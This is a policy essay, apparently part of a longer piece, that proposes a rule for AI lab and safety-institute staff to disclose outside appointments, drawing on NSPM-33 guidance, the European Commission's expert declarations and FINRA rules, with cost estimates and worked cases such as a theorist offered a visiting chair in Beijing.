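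Suppose the UK institute has developed a test of whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon. It might explain the general method to Zeng, whose Beijing institute appears to evaluate Chinese models and could use it. It would probably withhold the questions and any answers from unreleased models, since it could not control who saw them at Zeng's other institutions. It might give CCID only what the UK institute had already published. An American agency would need legal advice before it sent controlled technology to BAAI. Other governments have more freedom, and Singapore has already worked with BAAI on testing models for weaknesses.

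If the UK institute knew only that its contacts belonged to CnAISDA, it could not make these distinctions. It would have to either treat every member like CCID and withhold safety methods worth sharing even with a rival, or treat every member like a university and risk revealing too much.

Disclosing a researcher's appointments shows where information might go but can't stop it from going there. China's National Intelligence Law applies to every member of the network, so a foreign institute should not send a list of working jailbreaks to any of them, even those who disclose all their appointments.

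Public lists of affiliations can also be incomplete. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced CnAISDA's role and appears closely connected to it, but its website did not mention her. She leads the Tsinghua policy centre on the Pentagon's research list. Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish its exact relationship to the government. A foreign institute would want to know which ministry, if any, could ask to see what it shared with CnAISDA.

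Chinese institutions have good reason to ask the same of their foreign counterparts. They can look up the declared interests of all 60 members of the EU panel, but not the outside posts of a guest researcher at CAISI.

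## A balanced disclosure rule, worked through

A frontier lab or safety institute could borrow most of a fair disclosure rule from existing rules. US research funders, the European Commission and the regulator of American stockbrokers have all written rules on outside work, and each handles part of the problem well. The model rule described here combines those parts. No lab or institute has adopted it, and its time limits are proposals unless they come from a source.

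The fullest source is the White House's (2022) guidance to funding agencies on carrying out NSPM-33, the presidential memorandum on research security. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) contains the declaration form for its panel of AI experts. The brokers' rule appears in the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026). It comes from FINRA, a private body that oversees US brokerage firms under the Commission's supervision. Nearly half of the 635,055 people registered with FINRA report another business, so FINRA has had to decide which outside jobs a firm can safely ignore.

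### Who discloses and which ties count

The duty to disclose depends on what a person has access to, so it covers contractors, secondees, interns and part-time professors as well as employees. The three access tiers come from the Just Security article on vetting AI staff, but the middle tier here also includes people who attend meetings about unpublished training methods, even if they never work with an unreleased model.

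| Access tier | Who is in it | What they report | How far back |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Staff who use only ordinary company systems | Posts they hold or plan to take | Current posts only |
| Model | People who use unreleased models, run dangerous-capability tests or hear about unpublished methods | Posts, research support, talent programs and shares | Two years |
| Weights | People who can copy model weights or switch off safeguards | The same as for model access | Five years |

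Under the White House guidance, what people disclose also depends on their role. Scientists who lead a project report their posts and research support, while those who only review proposals report just their posts. The guidance advises agencies generally not to ask students for disclosures. A lab should depart from that advice, because an intern may see the same unreleased model as a senior researcher.

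The rule covers any post at another organisation that builds, studies, funds or regulates AI. Unpaid posts count, as they do under the White House guidance. The rule also covers applications to talent programs, and students and visitors whom another institution pays to work in the researcher's group, since they can carry knowledge home without the researcher travelling. Researchers must disclose a contract even if it forbids them to mention it. The White House guidance explicitly requires this too, and it lets funders ask for the contract itself.

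One-off lecture fees and unconditional gifts don't count, which also follows the White House guidance. Co-authorship and contact with former students don't count either, a new proposal that avoids the main complaint about the SAFE Research Act. The guidance exempts consulting that a university already permits, but a lab can't copy this exemption because the lab is the employer whose permission the consultant needs.

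Brokerage firms used to have to assess every paid side job, including refereeing and weekend bartending, which FINRA called "white noise". Its new rule covers only investment-related work. Shaw (2026) reported in *SEC warns new outside activity rule isn't a free-for-all* that brokerages welcomed the change, while regulators reminded them that they still had plenty of outside business to monitor. Several commenters on the proposal had wanted firms to keep being told about all outside business. At a lab, the best argument for that would be that employees with money troubles are easier to bribe, but a list of unrelated side jobs is a poor way to identify them.

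The European Commission asks its experts about any shareholding worth more than €10,000 or carrying at least 5% of the votes. That threshold would suit lab staff. Institute testers should report any shares in a company whose models the institute tests, because even a small holding can look bad when a verdict is close. The Commission also asks about the interests of spouses, children and parents. Testers should report any jobs or shares these relatives have at AI companies, but neither labs nor institutes should ask where anyone's relatives live.

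The form has a space for the other organisation's country but no list of suspect countries. A researcher at OpenAI who advises Anthropic answers the same questions as one with a professorship at Oxford or Fudan. The lab's lawyers still have to check restricted-entity lists and export rules.

The five-year look-back comes from the European Commission's form. Two years is enough for model access, because a five-year window would cover a recent graduate's entire doctorate and reviewers would learn little from it about current obligations. For a past post, reviewers mainly need to know whether the person still owes the institution anything. If a government puts a university on a list after someone has left it, the listing alone should not reduce that person's access.

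### Who reads the form

A security specialist and a researcher who understands the work both read each form that declares a tie. The line manager learns only the decision and any limits, because a manager may be too keen to keep a valued engineer or too ready to lose a difficult one.

On first reading, the reviewers see the tie and the person's access but not the person's name. They then check the answers against public sources, as the European Commission does with its applicants' publications. FINRA tells firms to check that people have described their outside work correctly, since they may misdescribe it "mistakenly or intentionally". According to the White House guidance, if a supposed consultant has co-written a paper with the client, the work probably involved research.

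The White House guidance recommends digital identifiers, which are permanent numbers that distinguish one researcher from another. Staff who have one could put it on the form, and reviewers could then reject a match with a different researcher of the same name in minutes.

For every tie, the reviewers ask four questions:

- What does the other organisation expect in return, such as hours, results, recruits or silence?
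- What can this person reach that the organisation would want?
- Could anyone force the organisation or the person to hand it over?
- Would a limit on access keep the two jobs apart?

The answers can depend on the university's country. China's National Intelligence Law makes the third question harder for a university in Beijing than for one in Paris. But this concern is about the university, so it counts equally against an American-born professor and a Chinese-born one.

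### Three possible decisions

The reviewers can allow the tie, allow it with limits on access, or refuse it. The European Commission's form leads to similar outcomes. Under its guidance, a declared interest is not necessarily a conflict, and officials can keep an expert out of particular meetings, drafting work or votes. Brokerage firms can also attach conditions to an outside activity or prohibit it. If the reviewers refuse a tie under the model rule, the person can't combine the outside post with their current access. They may give up the post or move to work that doesn't need the access, and nobody treats the request as misconduct.

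New staff declare their outside ties before they receive access. Current staff report a new outside post 30 days before they start it, and changes to an existing one within ten working days. Reviewers have ten working days to decide, or 30 if they need outside advice.

Staff with general access may start the post if they have heard nothing by the end of the notice period. FINRA takes a similar approach to most outside activities. A broker must notify the firm in advance, and the firm must assess the activity but doesn't have to approve it. FINRA considered requiring written approval for all outside activities but decided against it, partly because of the cost. People with model or weights access should wait for a written answer, because a mistake in their case could do much more damage.

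### Mistakes, penalties and appeals

When the rule takes effect, everyone has 90 days to correct old omissions. After that, people have 30 days to correct a mistake once they notice it, or ten working days from the reviewers' first question about it. Someone who corrects a first omission in time faces no penalty beyond closer checks, although the reviewers may still limit or refuse the outside tie.

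This promise goes further than the White House guidance, which encourages researchers to correct their forms but says only that agencies will take corrections into account. Organisations that report themselves have been offered more than that. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that an earlier Justice Department policy created a presumption against charging companies that reported their own national security offences, cooperated and fixed the problem, unless there were aggravating factors. The firm thinks a department-wide policy has probably replaced it. The US Department of Energy (DOE) offers contractors that handle classified information incentives to find and promptly report their own security lapses. An engineer who owns up risks a career, so a lab that wants individuals to be candid has to offer them at least as much as organisations get.

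The window doesn't excuse anything a person did in the outside post. Someone who declares a start-up job after giving the start-up a training recipe gets no protection for passing on the recipe.

| Conduct | Usual response |
|---|---|
| First omission, corrected in time | Closer checks for a year |
| Careless omission after the window has closed | Written warning and training |
| Repeated omissions, or ignoring a limit on access | Loss of sensitive access for six to twelve months |
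| A lie in answer to a direct question | Dismissal, unless there are strong mitigating facts |
| Evidence of theft | Immediate loss of access, an investigation and, where justified, a report to the police |

The White House guidance lists seven factors that can move a case up or down such a scale: the harm, the person's intent, what they knew of the rules, whether the act was part of a pattern, whether and when they came forward, what training they had, and any other mitigating factors. It also limits when agencies may punish a university for a researcher's omission, but they may do so if the university knew about the omission before it applied for the grant and did nothing. By the same logic, a manager who told an engineer not to bother with the form should share the blame.

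Before the lab refuses a tie or imposes a penalty, it gives the person its reasons in writing, along with the documents it relied on. The person then has 30 days to reply, as federal rules allow a researcher facing a funding ban. A panel of three people who had no part in the decision, one of them from outside the lab, hears any appeal within 20 working days. The lab may suspend the person's access during this process, but it keeps paying them. The right to know the reasons and contest them comes from the White House guidance, and many scientists in the NIH's reviews did not have it.

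### Who else sees the answers

The forms stay out of personnel files, and only the reviewers and the appeal panel can open them. The European Commission publishes its experts' declarations but asks search engines not to show them, and keeps the data only for the expert panel's term of office. A lab might keep forms for a year after someone leaves, in case it discovers a leak late, and then delete them.

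Institutes need to publish more than labs do because the public relies on the institutes' verdicts. An institute could list its testers' ties to AI companies by job title rather than name. It could keep unrelated posts, such as a chair at a foreign university, on the private form.

White House guidance lets US agencies tell each other about a suspected violation before a final decision. The model rule is stricter and lets a lab pass on an employee's form only if the employee agrees, the law compels it, or there is evidence of theft.

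Once a year, an independent statistician compares searches, waiting times, decisions and penalties under the rule for people of different origins who had similar ties and access. Staff volunteer their origin to the statistician, and the reviewers never see it. The White House guidance requires agencies to apply their rules without discrimination, but it doesn't prescribe a test like this one.

### What the rule would cost a lab of 1,000 people

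The figures for this example are invented. Suppose 13% of staff declare a tie. In a 2017 survey of brokerage firms, about 40% of brokers at firms that had received any notices had filed one, but the brokers' rule covered bartending and this one doesn't. Reviewers check public sources on everyone with access to model weights, a random fifth of those with model access, and a random twentieth of the rest. They refer the hardest ties to a full review, which includes reading the contract and interviewing the person.

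| Invented example | General | Model | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, each filing one form a year | 700 | 250 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Ties declared | 70 | 50 | 10 | 130 |
| People searched | 35 | 50 | 50 | 135 |
| Referrals to full review | 7 | 10 | 5 | 22 |
| Review hours | 280 | 375 | 215 | 870 |

The hours assume six minutes to log each form, two hours for each search and ten for each referral. A declared tie takes one hour to assess for general access, three for model access and six for weights access. For the model tier, the sum is:

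250 × 0.1 + 50 × 3 + 50 × 2 + 10 × 10 = 375 hours

The 870 hours are a little more than half of one full-time job. Staff would spend roughly another 410 hours filling in the forms, if a blank form takes 15 minutes and one that reports a tie takes 90. Reviewers would spend a quarter of their time on the 5% of staff with access to model weights, which is about right given what those staff could leak.

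Suppose the reviewers allow six of the 22 referrals without conditions, allow 12 with limits and refuse four. Then 114 of the 130 ties would go ahead without restriction.

Asking about every side job would take a lot of time. If half the staff in each tier declared something, as half of brokers do, there would be 500 ties to assess. With the assessment time per tie unchanged, this would add 595 hours, not counting any extra referrals, and most of that time would go on jobs unrelated to AI.

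### An alignment theorist with a visiting chair in Beijing

A theorist at a frontier lab develops methods for training models to behave as intended, and has access to the lab's models to test these methods. Peking University offers the theorist an unpaid visiting chair and covers travel. In return, the theorist would lecture for three weeks each summer and help supervise a doctoral student. The theorist declares the offer a month before accepting and attaches a translated contract.

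The contract does not require secrecy, recruiting or unpublished results. The lectures would spread methods that make AI safer, which is worth doing even in a rival country. The risk comes from the theorist's access, because someone who has read the lab's list of working jailbreaks could be pressured to reveal it in Beijing or could reveal one by using it as a classroom example.

The reviewers allow the theorist to take the chair, with limits on access. The theorist gives up access to working jailbreaks and to the results of dangerous-capability tests, and travels without a work laptop. A colleague runs any experiment that needs those materials and reports only whether the method worked. The theorist can teach anything the lab has published, and the lab has five working days to check unpublished lecture material.

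Under these limits, the theorist will learn less about how the newest models fail, which may slow the research. If it slows too much, the theorist can give up the chair and ask for full access again. The reviewers would check for any continuing obligations before restoring access.

If the same chair were in Paris, the reviewers would ask the same questions and still forbid lectures based on working jailbreaks. They might let the theorist keep seeing test results, since the French university would be less likely to face pressure to obtain them. If the Beijing contract had required the theorist to recruit two colleagues or hide the chair from the lab, the reviewers would have refused it.

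### An engineer with an undeclared start-up post

An engineer with access to model weights writes software for training large models. In January the engineer truthfully declares having no outside posts. In March the engineer becomes the unpaid chief technology officer of a San Francisco start-up that sells training software to other AI companies, and tells nobody at the lab. In August a reviewer doing the yearly search finds the engineer's photograph on the start-up's website.

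The lab suspends the engineer's access to the weights that day, keeps the engineer on full pay, and asks in writing about any outside work. It also checks the engineer's file transfers from well before March, because any copying may have started earlier, as Linwei Ding's seems to have.

The engineer replies within a week, admits holding the post and says that an unpaid job hadn't seemed to count. The records show no unusual copying. The reviewers refuse to approve the post, because the start-up sells the same kind of product that the engineer builds at the lab and no limit on access could separate the two jobs. The engineer faces no penalty for the omission. Once the engineer has resigned from the start-up, the lab restores access to the model weights, with closer checks for a year.

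The lab has lost nothing that it can identify, and a harsh penalty would lead other staff to deny everything when first questioned. Some people would still find this outcome too lenient, since the engineer had five months to speak up. If the engineer had claimed that the photograph showed someone else, and the lab had then obtained a signed contract, it would have had good grounds for dismissal after a hearing. If the lab had found signs of copying, it would have opened a theft investigation and allowed no correction window.

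The start-up's address makes no difference to any of these steps.

### An institute tester with a lab job and shares

A tester works four days a week at a government safety institute and one day at a frontier lab, and owns €40,000 of shares in the lab. The tester has declared both the lab job and the shares.

The reviewers refuse the lab job. Keeping the tester away from that lab's models would solve only part of the problem, because the institute also tests the lab's competitors and the tester would learn their secrets. The European Commission's experts face a similar bar. The call for applications is worded more strictly than the regulation on the panel, and rules out any contract with an AI provider, including at the time of applying.

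The tester chooses to stay at the institute and leave the lab. The shares remain a problem, because a poor result for the lab could lower their value and a poor result for a rival could raise it. The tester must sell them, and stay out of tests of the lab's and its rivals' models until they are sold. Selling could take months if the lab is private and rarely allows share sales. In the meantime, the tester can build general testing tools and try them on publicly available models.

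After the sale, the tester stays out of the former employer's evaluations for another year. This waiting period is a proposal, and a small institute might struggle to follow it if only two or three people know how to run a particular test. The institute could then let the tester explain the method to colleagues, while someone else runs the test and writes the verdict.

A tester who preferred the lab job could still help the institute openly as an outside adviser, without seeing any other company's unreleased models.

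### People who lie on the form

Spies and thieves won't disclose their outside appointments, and Ding ignored a stricter rule than this one. The form would mainly catch people like the theorist, who have an honest job and a risky contract, and people who hadn't realised that an unpaid post mattered. Stopping a determined thief has to depend mostly on limiting who can copy the weights.

The random searches give the rule some force against liars. If a search finds half of all hidden posts, someone with model access has a 10% chance of discovery each year, since reviewers search one person in five. Over three years the chance is:

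1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

For weights access, where reviewers search everyone, it would be about 88%. Both figures are probably too high, because a post hidden well enough to escape one search will often escape the next.

Reviewers also have to follow up warning signs between searches. FINRA holds brokerage firms to this duty. In one case it penalised a firm that saw online allegations that a broker's outside business was a Ponzi scheme but did not investigate. Following up such signs might have exposed Ding's start-up sooner.

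### Honest staff who suffer later

A researcher might declare a harmless professorship in 2027 and lose their job over it in 2029, after politics has changed. Researchers have good reason to fear this, because American universities encouraged foreign posts for years before some dismissed scientists who held them.

The lab can promise in the employment contract not to punish anyone for a tie it has approved in writing, unless the declaration was false or the facts have changed. If a new law or policy makes an approved tie unacceptable, the employee gets 90 days to end it. The White House guidance supports the general idea, since it tells agencies to avoid applying new rules retroactively in ways that needlessly harm researchers they already fund.

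A lab's promises don't bind Congress or prosecutors, however. Either could subpoena the forms, and a future law could penalise old ties. The lab should say so on the first page of the form. It can reduce the risk by collecting little information, leaving out co-authors and relatives, and deleting what it collects on time. Some risk remains for honest staff, especially for those with ties to China.

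### Neutral rules and unequal treatment

Reviewers could ask everyone the same questions and still be more suspicious of some people's answers. Hiding names on first reading helps only a little, because a degree and a professorship from Chinese universities still suggest where someone is from.

Searches can also be unequal. A reviewer who searches Chinese websites only for people with Chinese names would miss a contract like Charles Lieber's. Reviewers should therefore use the same sources and languages for every search, and should choose whom to search in the lower two tiers by lottery.

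The yearly comparison would need several years of data. Suppose that staff of Chinese origin declared 20 of the 50 ties in the model tier, and reviewers limited or refused five of them (25%). Of the other 30 ties, they limited or refused three (10%). If reviewers treated everyone alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one year in four. After three years at the same rates, the totals would be 15 of 60 and 9 of 90, and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 40. Several labs could pool their figures to get an answer sooner.

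A gap would justify reopening the files but wouldn't prove bias, because the staff of Chinese origin might have held more demanding contracts. Reviewers who had not seen the original decisions could judge the same ties again with names and countries removed. If they imposed fewer limits, the lab would have to decide how much of the difference the National Intelligence Law could justify.

Competition for staff could weaken the rule without the effect showing up in statistics. The SEC's notice acknowledges that people may choose firms for their policies on outside work, which could push some firms towards "a light touch". Frontier labs compete even harder for researchers, and a lab with a strict rule could lose people to one that never asks about outside work. The labs could avoid this by agreeing on a common minimum standard, although they would need advice on competition law first.

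### What each camp would still reject

Supporters of a ban would object to the theorist's professorship in Beijing, arguing that no lab can see what happens there and that access limits cannot remove the valuable knowledge a theorist already has. They are right about the second point, especially if the theorist has spent years at the lab. A lab that shared their view could refuse all posts at military-linked institutions and keep the rest of the rule. Refusing every post in China would be harder to justify, because it would also stop people from teaching safety methods there.

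Most of the rule matches what universities and others who favour risk review already support. They would probably object to the paperwork. JASON expected few projects to need any restriction, yet the rule would require 700 people with no sensitive access to fill in a form every year. They might also worry that busy reviewers would meet a ten-day deadline by attaching limits to anything unfamiliar. The lab could check for this by counting how often the appeal panel removes a limit.

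Advocates of open research would object to asking about honorary posts without any sign of misconduct. Many scientists of Chinese descent already avoid federal grants because they fear making mistakes on the forms, and another form could drive some of them away from the labs. This objection is strongest for staff with general access and much weaker for the 50 people who could copy the weights. Dropping staff with general access from the rule would save 280 of the 870 review hours, and the lab would still ask them about outside posts if they later applied for model access.
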